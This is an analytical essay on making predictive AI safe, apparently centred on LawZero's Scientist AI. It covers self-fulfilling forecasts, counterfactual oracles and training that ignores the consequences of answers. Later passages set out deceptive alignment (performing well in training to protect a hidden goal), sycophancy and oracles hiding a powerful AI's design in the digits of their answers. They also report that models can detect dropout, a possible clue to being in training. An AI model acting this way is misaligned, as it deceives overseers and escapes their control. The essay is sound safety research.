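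Oesterheld and colleagues did find a rule that keeps the error as small as one likes for yes-or-no questions, but it penalises mistakes very unevenly. With an influence of 0.6, holding the error below 0.7 percentage points would mean penalising a mistake near a probability of two thirds about 1,200 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. A network trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near one half. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee is similarly lopsided, and that no rule can give the guarantee when there are more than two outcomes. The forecaster would also always favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on how the designers had set up the rule, and that choice would determine whether it caused the bank run.

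Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No single forecast can be true, because any forecast up to 70 per cent leads to a death rate of 90 per cent, and any higher forecast leads to one of 20 per cent. The forecast with the best score is 70 per cent, the highest that still denies the patient extra care.

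The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each choice of treatment. The forecast affects the patient only through the doctors' choice, so fixing that choice removes the influence. But the hospital then observes only the outcome of the treatment it chose, and the forecaster can gain by misreporting the other. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants an outcome that has probability 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another. An honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.69, because the decision-maker picks the better action. If the forecaster says 0.2 for the better action, the decision-maker picks the worse one, and the forecaster's honest 0.25 for that action has an expected loss of only 0.56.

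Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and score each by how much it beats the other. If both are honest, they tie at zero whichever action the decision-maker takes, so neither gains from a more predictable result. Suppose instead that one dishonestly says 0.2 for the better action while the honest one says 0.5. A decision-maker who goes by the more favourable forecast for each action still takes the better one, and the dishonest predictor loses by 0.22. Hudson proves that this method leads to the best action in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives predictors a reason to be honest.

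Hudson also trained small networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that accounted for how forecasts affected the choice of action. Networks trained alone became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate across all the actions, and the simulated user stopped benefiting from further training. Competition prevented this and also reduced manipulation that networks had already learned.

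The proofs assume that both predictors have the same information, though the experiments suggest that small differences do no harm. A bigger limitation is that the list of actions has to cover the ways a forecast can affect the outcome. It can do so when a hospital decides who gets extra care, but a forecast that a bank may fail affects the outcome through the uncontrolled reactions of thousands of depositors who read it.

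### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Another approach is to score only answers that can't have influenced the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle that does this.

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle writes down an answer.
2. With a small probability, a random device triggers an "erasure". Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the result and scores the answer against it.
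3. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The reward is I × S, where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 if not. An oracle that maximises this reward will give the answer that would score best if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately considered an oracle that would escape if that increased its reward. Manipulating a reader doesn't increase such an oracle's reward, because people read its answer only when the reward is already zero.

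*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a diagram of two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the world without readers, so no path leads to it from the world with readers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasure into the model the system plans with, so operators don't have to hide any real answers.

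Counterfactual answers are well suited to warnings. Without a published forecast, the hospital patient would get no extra care, so the oracle gives a risk of 0.90. Doctors read this and give the extra care, which lowers the risk to 0.20. The forecast is then wrong, but it has led to better treatment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

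For other purposes the error is a drawback. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed baseline. When people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of the baseline plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned the baselines almost perfectly, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company with a baseline of 6, it forecast 6 and the company earned 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication.

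The method also requires real tests of answers that nobody has read. To score an answer about whether a treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer was erased. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if these happen once in a hundred questions, a thousand training examples take about 100,000 questions. If people still want an answer after an erasure and put the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer will depend on how people react to the second one's.

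Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a different design, the low-bandwidth oracle, for cases where people need to read every answer. It can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, since a single "yes" could start a bank run. They advise against asking questions where naming a possibility makes it likely.

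### Oracles blind to their own effects

A counterfactual oracle may still understand that people read its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a 2023 forum post by Rubi and Johannes, proposes a stronger requirement. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores any connection between its prediction and the world when choosing the prediction. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it sees only one right answer and no outcome it could influence.

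Training on historical data doesn't determine whether an oracle will be blind in this way. None of the data show the oracle's own answers affecting anything, so several different ways of answering fit the data equally well. The trained system might predict what would happen without its answer, or what will happen given its answer. If two answers would be fixed points, it might report either one, or pick the one with the better expected score. It might optimize its accuracy on only the current question, or its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever get. In the second case, it would have an incentive to steer people towards asking many easy questions.

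Rubi and Johannes give one reason for optimism. A system that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out what to report. A system that just reports its estimates skips the second step and does equally well in training. If training favours simpler procedures, it may produce the second kind of system, which has no preference between fixed points. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a capable system, and Rubi and Johannes say they don't know how to make training more likely to produce a consequence-blind oracle.

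They also distinguish causal from acausal influence. An oracle's answer has a causal influence on the people who read it. It may also be evidence of what copies of the oracle or similar systems will answer, because they run the same or similar calculations. An oracle exerts acausal influence if it chooses an answer partly because of what that answer indicates about theirs. For example, it might give a slightly worse answer that makes later questions easier, because this would indicate that its copies were doing the same. An oracle optimising only for its current question could still do this if it expected copies to make that question easier in return. In training, it would be indistinguishable from an oracle that ignored its copies.

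Steven Byrnes proposed a more direct way to make an oracle blind. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the system builds a model of the world that contains no concept of "me". It may learn from news stories that a research project is running on a supercomputer in Mexico without identifying the project as itself. Since it doesn't represent its own calculations as having effects, it can't plan around those effects. To look for a cancer cure, users would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody finds one within ten years, and then try that treatment.

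But the oracle can still learn about itself as part of the world. Once its cancer cure is famous, the most likely way for anyone to cure Alzheimer's may be for the scientists in Mexico to ask the oracle. To predict what happens next, the oracle has to predict its own answer, so it is again looking for a fixed point. Byrnes suggested asking instead about a world in which the discoverers have no access to an oracle.

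A commenter raised a more basic objection: a self-unaware oracle might well be safe, but nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system will be self-unaware. Knowing that you affect the world helps you predict it, so training for accuracy may well produce this knowledge. After the discussion, Byrnes withdrew one example of self-unawareness, any system that performs a fixed calculation, and conceded that another, the idealised predictor Solomonoff induction, was far from obvious. Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-awareness but has still produced things that preserve themselves and gather resources.

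### Several oracles at once

Making an oracle ignore the effects of its own answer is less useful when someone else is publishing answers too. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's.

In the 0.1 + 0.6p example, suppose that people react to whichever forecast is left when the other one is erased. If oracle B announces b, oracle A's best answer is a = 0.1 + 0.6b. Likewise, b = 0.1 + 0.6a. The only solution is a = b = 0.25, which is the fixed point the erasures were supposed to rule out. In the bank example, both oracles could forecast the run, and each would be right to, given the other's forecast. This can happen even if neither oracle has goals. The companies could agree to erase both forecasts at the same time,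 but this would work only if every other widely read forecaster joined them.

A single oracle can run into the same problem if it makes predictions about a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world would still want an answer, so they would probably build another oracle and ask it. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle could avoid this only by predicting a world in which nobody can build oracles, and they know of no way to train a system to do that. Such predictions would also be of limited use for questions about a world full of AI.

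Oracles could also cooperate without communicating. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a scenario in which two counterfactual oracles each hide in their answer the design for a powerful AI that would give the other oracle the highest possible reward. The design could go into the least significant digits of a number, where it would hardly reduce accuracy. Neither oracle can gain from its own hidden message, since people read that message only when the oracle's reward is already zero. But if the two reason alike, each can expect the other to hide one too. Low-bandwidth oracles could do the same by each contributing a small piece of the design.

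This depends on the oracles pursuing reward and reasoning in a particular way, and the post says it needn't happen in every case. A commenter argued that even oracles with no goals could fall into something similar. In the commenter's example, one oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. If both forecasts happened to encode the same hostile AI, that AI might then control prices and harvests so that both forecasts came true. The commenter suggested that each oracle should imagine its own algorithm returning nothing wherever it runs, which would also remove similar oracles from the simulation.

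The semiconductor example seems a more realistic worry. It needs only two accurate forecasters and a public that listens to both, whereas the commenter doesn't explain why the oracles would arrive at such an unusual pair of forecasts rather than another consistent pair.

### Asking what would happen if the answer were released

LawZero's proposal doesn't rely on blindness. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an intervention, and would train the Predictor to say how likely an event would be if the system released a particular answer. This question has a definite answer for each possible release, so the target of training isn't circular. The scaffold code then looks for an answer q that satisfies

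q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability that y is true in context x. In other words, the Predictor should still give the answer q after taking into account the effects of releasing it. In the 0.1 + 0.6p example, the code could try several values. Releasing 0 would make the probability 0.10, releasing 0.50 would make it 0.40, and releasing 0.25 would make it 0.25, so the code releases 0.25.

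| Example | Best-scoring answer | Counterfactual answer | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.98 |
| Probability 0.1 + 0.6p | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Hospital patient | 0.70 | 0.90 | None |

The counterfactual answers assume that without a forecast, the bank run and the announced event each have a probability of 0.10, and the patient gets no extra care.

When there are several consistent answers, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit. One such criterion is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which would be 0.10 for the bank. If the scaffold's code instead preferred the answer with the lower expected error, it would cause the bank run, as a score-seeking oracle would, though an audit should reveal this.

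An explicit rule can still be hard to write. In a two-candidate election where forecasting a win for either candidate would help that candidate win, a rule for choosing between the forecasts is also a rule for choosing the winner. The safest course may be to publish no forecast.

When no answer is consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could release the one closest to being consistent. For the hospital patient, releasing 0.70 would lead to a death rate of 0.90, a mismatch of 0.20, while releasing any higher figure would lead to a death rate of 0.20, a mismatch of more than 0.50. The scaffold would therefore release 0.70, the same answer the score-seeking oracle gives, and the patient would get no extra care. LawZero's guardrail might not block this answer, because it compares the harm from releasing an answer with the harm from withholding it, and the patient might get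 no extra care without a forecast either.

It would be better to tell the doctors that the risk is 0.90 without extra care and 0.20 with it. The Predictor could give both figures, since they answer ordinary questions about interventions. It should also have no incentive to misreport either one, provided that its training ignores what happens after an answer is released.

All of this requires the Predictor to know how people will react to its answers, and historical records contain no reactions to a system that didn't yet exist. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small, artificial situations in which the system's predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. They also assume that the same mechanisms produce past and future events, so that reactions to earlier forecasters are informative. A small mistake about people's reactions may not matter much. If the Predictor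 thought the influence in the 0.1 + 0.6p example was 0.5 instead of 0.6, the scaffold would release 0.20 and the true probability would be 0.22. But if the bank's depositors panicked at any forecast above 0.05, releasing the supposedly safe 0.10 would start the run.

Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave interacting Predictors to future work. If two companies publish forecasts about the same bank, which answers are consistent for each company depends on what the other releases. A scaffold that chooses the safer answer for one company can't prevent a bank run that the other company's forecast has already started.

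## Training that ignores the consequences of answers

LawZero's way of handling forecasts that change the world works only if training never rewards the Predictor for changing it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to predict how the team will do at the World Cup. The player could make the prediction correct by predicting a loss and then playing badly.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a Predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether those effects have happened, are predicted or are wanted. This rule applies to the objective, which scores the network; the update rule, which adjusts its weights; and the choice of checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. Developers can't avoid the rule by replacing the world with a simulation, because Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude training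 for anticipated future performance.

The Predictor may still answer questions about consequences. Training may penalise it for misjudging how likely a bank is to fail after a forecast, but not for the failure itself.

### Three training signals

Suppose a hospital asks a network how likely a new drug is to work, and past records show that 30 per cent of comparable drugs worked. If training scores the network by its fit to those records, the average log loss is 0.61 for an answer of 0.3 and 0.79 for an answer of 0.6. Nothing anyone does after reading the answer can change the records, so 0.3 stays the best answer.

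Now suppose training rewards human approval. Raters read the network's answers, and training makes it give more of the kinds they like. If they approve of a hopeful 0.6 more often than a discouraging 0.3, training pushes the network towards 0.6. A rater's approval is an effect of the answer, though a small and immediate one. LawZero blames this kind of training for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Raters who knew the records well would approve of 0.3, so this training can reward true answers, but only as far as raters can check them.

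A third possibility is to reward success in an environment. If the network earns a reward whenever the hospital buys the drug, the best answer is whichever one persuades the hospital to buy. That answer might be 0.9, and it might differ between doctors. Rewarding patients' recovery would be better, but it would still reward the network for any answer that leads doctors to do the right thing, whether or not the answer is true.

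### The posterior as the target

Fitting past records doesn't determine what a network should say about questions that the records leave open. Bengio and colleagues use the Bayesian posterior as the target for every question:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior, D_n is the fixed dataset of n records, and the formula gives the probability that y is true in context x. The objective, J, is zero only when the Predictor, Q, equals P_n. They call this target honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the question. It can still be wrong if the data or the prior is poor.

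Nobody can compute the posterior, so training has to approach it indirectly. Bengio and colleagues describe training as removing inconsistencies. For example, suppose a network gives rain a probability of 0.5, wind given rain 0.4, and rain and wind together 0.3. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and training can penalise the difference without anyone observing the weather. A network can be consistent and still wrong, so its answers must also fit the data. Bengio and colleagues state what J must achieve but don't commit to a formula for it.

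### Shuffling the future

An auditor can look for forbidden rewards by reading the training code, but might miss a preference that nobody wrote down. Bengio and colleagues therefore also give a mathematical definition, based on the idea that swapping equally likely futures should not change how training works if it has no preference among them.

A shuffle, σ, rearranges a list of every possible world, each with a complete past and future, without changing any world's past or the prior probability of any event. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and a shop will open only if it lands heads. One shuffle swaps heads with tails. It also swaps the shop being open with it being closed, because swapping only the coin would break the link between the coin and the shop.

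Write σy for the event that y becomes after the shuffle, and σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled version. Consequence-invariance then means

- for a predictor: Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)
- for an objective: J(σQ) = J(Q)
- for an update: ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

where ν is the probability that training turns the network at step t − 1 into the network at step t. In the coin example, an invariant predictor must give heads and tails the same probability.

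Suppose two events have the same prior probability, and the objective gives a lower loss to predictors whose answers bring about the first. A shuffle that swaps the events turns such a predictor into one that brings about the second, so its loss should rise. But invariance requires the loss to stay the same, so an invariant objective can't include this preference.

The exact posterior is invariant, and the proof is short:

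1. By definition, P_n(σy | σx) is P_0(σy and σx and D_n) divided by P_0(σx and D_n).
2. The dataset belongs to the past, which the shuffle leaves alone, so we can replace D_n with σD_n.
3. The numerator and the denominator are now prior probabilities of shuffled events. A shuffle doesn't change prior probabilities, so the ratio equals P_0(y and x and D_n) divided by P_0(x and D_n), which is P_n(y | x).

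Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is also invariant. A half-trained network will almost certainly not be invariant, because its errors will be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance only of the objective and the training process.

### A random walk with self-fulfilling forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a marker that moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. Suppose it starts at 0. Before each step, the system publishes the probability that the marker will move right, and the true probability then equals the published one, provided that it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. (The printed formula has an inequality the wrong way round for this, but the discussion makes the intention clear.)

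Publishing any forecast in this range makes it correct, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. It could bring the marker to +5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above. The marker would then drift right by half a step per turn and first reach 5 after ten turns on average.

The relevant shuffle is a mirror that swaps left and right at every step. It turns a forecast of 0.75 at +3 into a forecast of 0.25 at −3. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

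Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

at every position z, which also means that it must forecast 0.5 at 0.

| Position | Steering to +5 | Steering to 0 | Steering to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| +3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Invariant? | No | Yes | Yes |

No invariant predictor can pull the marker to +5 from both sides. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition allows steering to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It also allows a predictor to steer the marker to around either +5 or −5, as long as chance decides which. A predictor that held a price steady might also satisfy the definition if the prior treated rises and falls alike.

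More symmetry gives more protection. In one variant, the positions form a ring, and the starting point is chosen at random after deployment. Shuffles can then rotate the whole ring, so no position is special and an invariant predictor can't steer to any of them.

### Limits of the definition

The result for the random walk depends on the prior, which treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely. If the prior had instead assigned probability 1 to the published forecasts steering the marker to +5, the posterior would have done the same, and a predictor that steered the marker there would have counted as invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way.

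The definition also requires that the shuffled events can be described. Tails is an obvious partner for heads, but the partner of "the laboratory loses its funding" might be an arbitrary collection of outcomes that happens to have the same probability. If no question of reasonable length describes that collection, the condition on the predictor doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues say that protection grows with the number of usable symmetries, and that they haven't analysed this.

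The property is hard to test from outside because a tester would have to find a shuffle that moves the relevant event. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and say they may eventually want a weaker one. The condition on updates seems especially hard to meet. Networks generalise from one sentence to similar ones, and a shuffle can turn similar sentences into very different ones, so ordinary training probably won't update a network and its shuffled version in the same way.

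Bengio and colleagues also leave open exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the rule against explicit signals. For now, the rule seems more useful in practice than the definition, because an auditor can check training code against it.

### Keeping forecasts from changing beliefs

One way to satisfy the explicit rule is to divide the objective into two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

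Q_past contains the Predictor's answers about the dataset and about the causes and mechanisms that explain it. Q_future contains the Predictor's answers about what will happen, including the effects of releasing its forecasts. J_past checks the explanations against the data, and J_future checks whether the forecasts follow from the explanations.

Training reduces a loss by following its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The stop-gradient, sg, makes the program treat a quantity as fixed when it calculates the gradient. Training can then adjust forecasts to fit beliefs, but not the reverse.

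The two theories of the hospital records predict recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.58 if everyone has the treatment. Suppose the network gives each theory a probability of 0.5, which implies a recovery rate of 0.64, but forecasts 0.70. Training could remove the mismatch by lowering the forecast to 0.64 or by raising the first theory's probability to 1. The stop-gradient allows only the first change. Without it, a forecast that training favoured for some other reason, such as its effect on the world, could distort the probabilities the network gives to theories of how the illness works.

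Bengio and colleagues also block gradients through released answers. Training may include imagined sequences in which the system forecasts a bank run and the run follows. Without the block, the gradient would show which forecast would have made the rest of the sequence easier to predict.

The separation may not be complete in practice. If one network produces both sets of answers, an update that corrects a forecast can also shift a belief, because the two share weights. J_past should reverse that shift if the data determine the belief, but in the hospital example they don't. Bengio and colleagues say they haven't analysed whether this objective satisfies the formal definition.

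### Selection after deployment

The dataset stays fixed during a training run, but a developer will want newer data for the next run. Bengio and colleagues would let the new dataset include the observed effects of earlier answers as ordinary records. They forbid using those effects to choose between checkpoints, and an older experiment shows why.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a learner repeatedly guess two random numbers, each averaging zero. Training penalised squared error, so guessing 0 for both was best in any single round. But a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other exactly zero in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected error in the current round, but if the other number normally has a variance of 1, it lowers the expected error in the next round by 1.

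Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the loss function hadn't changed, the learners often came to guess above 0.5, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. When the researchers copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and a single type often came to dominate. Selection increased these changes only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which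 suggests that the problem may not show up in weak systems. The simulation is crude, and the researchers built the drift into it, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be on a real platform.

Removing selection doesn't always remove the problem. In another test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting raised its reward by half a point in the current round but lowered it by a full point in the next. Training gave the learner credit only for the current round, so it should have learned to defect. Yet Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward for each action, settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so most of its records of cooperation came from rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds had higher rewards. This is the same error as judging a treatment by the recovery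 rates of patients whom doctors chose to treat. This result occurred only when the researchers set the starting conditions to favour cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's actions went to the next one. This nearly eliminated the failures in both simple tests, apart from some cooperation in small populations, but it didn't noticeably reduce the drift in the recommender.

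These results support the ban on choosing checkpoints by their performance after deployment. But Bengio and colleagues still allow developers to choose by performance on the fixed dataset, and the effects of earlier predictions may still influence that choice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) counts it as a feedback loop when earlier predictions affect either the training data or the validation data, which developers hold back to compare models. Suppose an earlier Predictor caused several bank runs by forecasting them. A new checkpoint that also tends to forecast runs will do well on records of those runs, even though nobody has released its answers. Records of the earlier system's published forecasts would help, because a Predictor could then treat those forecasts as a cause of the runs.

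### Retraining without selection

Retraining can also weaken the influence of earlier answers. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes that depend partly on a model's predictions and partly on something the model can't affect. On a video platform, for example, people may watch a video because it is good or because the platform predicted they would and promoted it. If quality contributes 10 per cent and the prediction 90 per cent, and each new model fits the data produced under the last one, each round leaves 90 per cent of the previous round's error. About half the initial error is gone after seven rounds, and the predictions approach the video's quality. When the model's influence is even stronger, a penalty on large predictions can make retraining recover the right ranking of videos, though not the right values.

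The same mathematics applies to language models that developers retrain on a mixture of fresh text and the models' own output. If a tenth of each round's text is fresh and developers discard the old text, half of the initial distortion disappears in about seven rounds. If they keep all the old text, as developers usually do, Hardt's formula implies that halving the distortion takes roughly a thousand rounds. If all the new text comes from the model itself, the distortion never shrinks.

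Hardt's results assume a source of data that the model doesn't influence and a fairly regular response to its predictions. The response in the bank run isn't regular in this way, so retraining can settle on either forecast. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a more general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A widely used Predictor would therefore find it harder to learn what the world would be like without its answers.

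### Developers who keep the models they like

Even when every training run follows the rule, people can create the forbidden reward without writing any code, by choosing among trained networks. Suppose one trained network in a hundred tends to flatter its users, and a company trains a hundred networks and releases the one its customers like best. The chance that at least one of the hundred is a flatterer is 63 per cent. If customers always prefer a flatterer, the company will release one 63 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if it picked a network at random.

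The same thing can happen more slowly when companies abandon training methods whose products sell badly. These decisions are rare compared with the millions of updates in a training run, so they select much less precisely. But they are harder to audit, because they take place in meetings and markets.

Banning all such choices would be unreasonable. If a Predictor caused serious harm, its developer should withdraw it and train a different one, but doing so also selects on consequences. It favours systems that do no harm and systems whose harm nobody notices. A partial remedy would be to find and correct the error in the data or the objective that explains the harm, instead of training new networks until one causes no complaints.

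### Learned tool use

A Predictor might answer better if it could search a database or run a simulation. Bengio and colleagues would allow this only to reduce error on the current question. After contextualization, the Predictor would condition on the results. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its success must be measured by improvement in J, not by its effect on the world.

It is easiest to ensure that training ignores the consequences of answers when the system's tools can only read. Suppose a question asks whether a certain web page will mention a drug tomorrow, and the system can post comments on that page. If training rewards accurate forecasts, the system can learn to make its forecast come true by posting a comment that mentions the drug. A fixed dataset prevents this because a comment cannot change an outcome already recorded.

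Training on saved copies of databases and logs of past tool use would therefore be safer than training on live tools, but the system might learn to use tools less skilfully. Bengio and colleagues say that training the Predictor on the results of its own interactions with the world would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove.

### Do today's pretrained models qualify?

Developers usually train a language model first on a large collection of text (pretraining) and later on human approval or success at tasks. The later stages break the rule directly. Pretraining comes much closer to following it, because it scores the model's next-word predictions against text that already exists. The pretraining loss also satisfies the formal condition on objectives, since it depends only on answers about past text, which no shuffle changes.

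Whether a particular pretrained model meets the whole rule depends on decisions outside the loss. If its developers chose the data mix or the checkpoint by how useful the finished assistant was, they selected for the consequences of its answers. The training text may also contain earlier models' output and people's reactions to it.

Developers may even write training text to change a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI, which greatly reduced misaligned choices. But writing text for this purpose conflicts with Bengio and colleagues' assumption that the dataset serves only as evidence about the world. A developer who starts from a pretrained model may therefore have to choose between text that makes the model behave better and text that keeps its training neutral.

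A pretrained model that obeyed the rule completely would still predict what people write, so a short program could turn it into an imitator. LawZero would instead train a Predictor from scratch. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Bengio, says this would be expensive at full scale. A developer who wanted to save money by starting from a pretrained model would need records of how its makers chose the data and the checkpoint, because the finished weights don't show those choices.

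## Whether hidden goals could arise in a predictor anyway

If training does not depend on the consequences of a network's answers, it never rewards the network for pursuing a goal in the world. A goal could still arise by accident, because training adjusts the network according to its outputs, and many internal computations can produce the same outputs. One of them could be an inner optimiser, a process that searches for outputs that serve its own objective.

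In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter reconstruct and reject six arguments that a strong predictive network trained to imitate people might contain a dangerous agent. Their first reason for thinking such networks are safe is that a network that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. Cohen also co-wrote Bengio's 2025 and 2026 papers.

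This reason doesn't apply to the Scientist AI, because it is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which could include correct answers to questions no human can answer, such as how to take control. But most of the replies to the individual arguments are about what could develop inside any network trained to predict, so they matter here too.

### Choosing what to compute

The oldest of the arguments comes from a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In Cohen and Hutter's version, it goes like this:

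1. Imitating people means predicting what they will do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about.
3. These decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. For most goals, the best strategy is to take control of humanity first, if possible, and then use every available resource.
5. The part of the network that directs attention will recognise this and act on it.

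Cohen and Hutter doubt step 4, because accurately predicting one thing is a short-term goal. Their main objection is to step 5. To choose well, the part that directs attention needs a model of what its choices do. A simple model covers only their effects within the computation, such as thinking about a patient's illness leading to a better forecast than thinking about the weather. A more complicated model also covers their effects on the physical computer and everything it can influence. If no choice has yet had a visible effect outside the computation, both models fit all past experience, and the simpler one is more plausible. A part with the simple model has no reason to look for ways to influence the world, so it probably won't find any.

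Cohen and Hutter argue that a good predictor's model of Earth covers what the computer it runs on actually does, whereas choosing between actions requires a model of what would happen if the computer did something else. Connecting hypothetical choices to the model of Earth adds complexity, even though the model already includes the computer.

This reply seems good for a network that only predicts old text. It is weaker for LawZero's Predictor, which would learn to estimate what happens if the system releases one answer instead of another. The Predictor would already have much of the complexity that Cohen and Hutter consider an unlikely addition. An inner optimiser would still have to use that knowledge for a purpose training never rewarded, but it wouldn't have to develop it from scratch.

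Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that if a network can simulate a human reasoning about how to achieve a goal, the ability to reason this way must exist somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose the routine works out which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured. No computers will be made unless something sends the emails, and the argument includes no reason why another part of the network would send them. Similarly, the move-grader played no moves until someone added a line of code to play the move it graded highest.

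### Behaving well until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues described a different danger in 2019, called deceptive alignment. Applied to prediction, the argument runs as follows:

1. A network could predict well by working out how people are likely to behave and reporting the result.
2. It could also contain an agent with some other goal that controls the network's output.
3. This agent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will change its weights if it predicts badly, and that its later outputs will affect the world.
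4. It therefore predicts well during training to protect its goal, and pursues the goal afterwards.
5. Both kinds of network do equally well in training, so the loss can't distinguish them.

Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen. Cohen and Hutter add that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, and that nobody has shown they extend to imitation.

They reject step 3 because training gives an agent no reason to acquire these beliefs. The agent exists only because it helps the network make the current prediction. It can do that without believing that the world continues after the next update, or that some future network will be the same agent.

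Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the agent could protect itself. They argue that some part of the network must do the predicting, and that during training the agent's only useful job is to approve what that part produces, which takes no intelligence. Training would tend to replace the agent with something that always approves, or repurpose its weights. The agent can't prevent this through its choice of outputs, because doing anything other than approving would make the predictions less accurate. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive, and that it gets more complicated if the agent and the predicting part share weights. Even then, they expect the agent's unused abilities to fade, much as a network that could identify musicians from recordings would lose that skill if it were then trained only on images.

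In an online debate about predictors, one participant noted that a network could also predict perfectly in training and then crash forever once people started using it. Few people worry about this, so a perfect training record doesn't make a hidden agent likely either. The participant also expected an agent to develop gradually, and thought that early versions would sometimes mistake training for real use and distort an answer, so training would weaken them. The other side replied that an agent too limited to see any benefit in distorting its answers wouldn't make this mistake, and that by the time it saw the benefit, it might also understand why it should wait until training was over.

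### Can a network notice that it is in training?

An experiment by LawZero bears on step 3. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. Some developers use it during training to make a network more robust and turn it off afterwards. A network that could detect dropout would therefore have a clue that it was in training, regardless of its input text.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, applied either dropout or random noise to its internal activations while it processed one of them, and asked it to identify that sentence. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time or more, and most reached 100 per cent.

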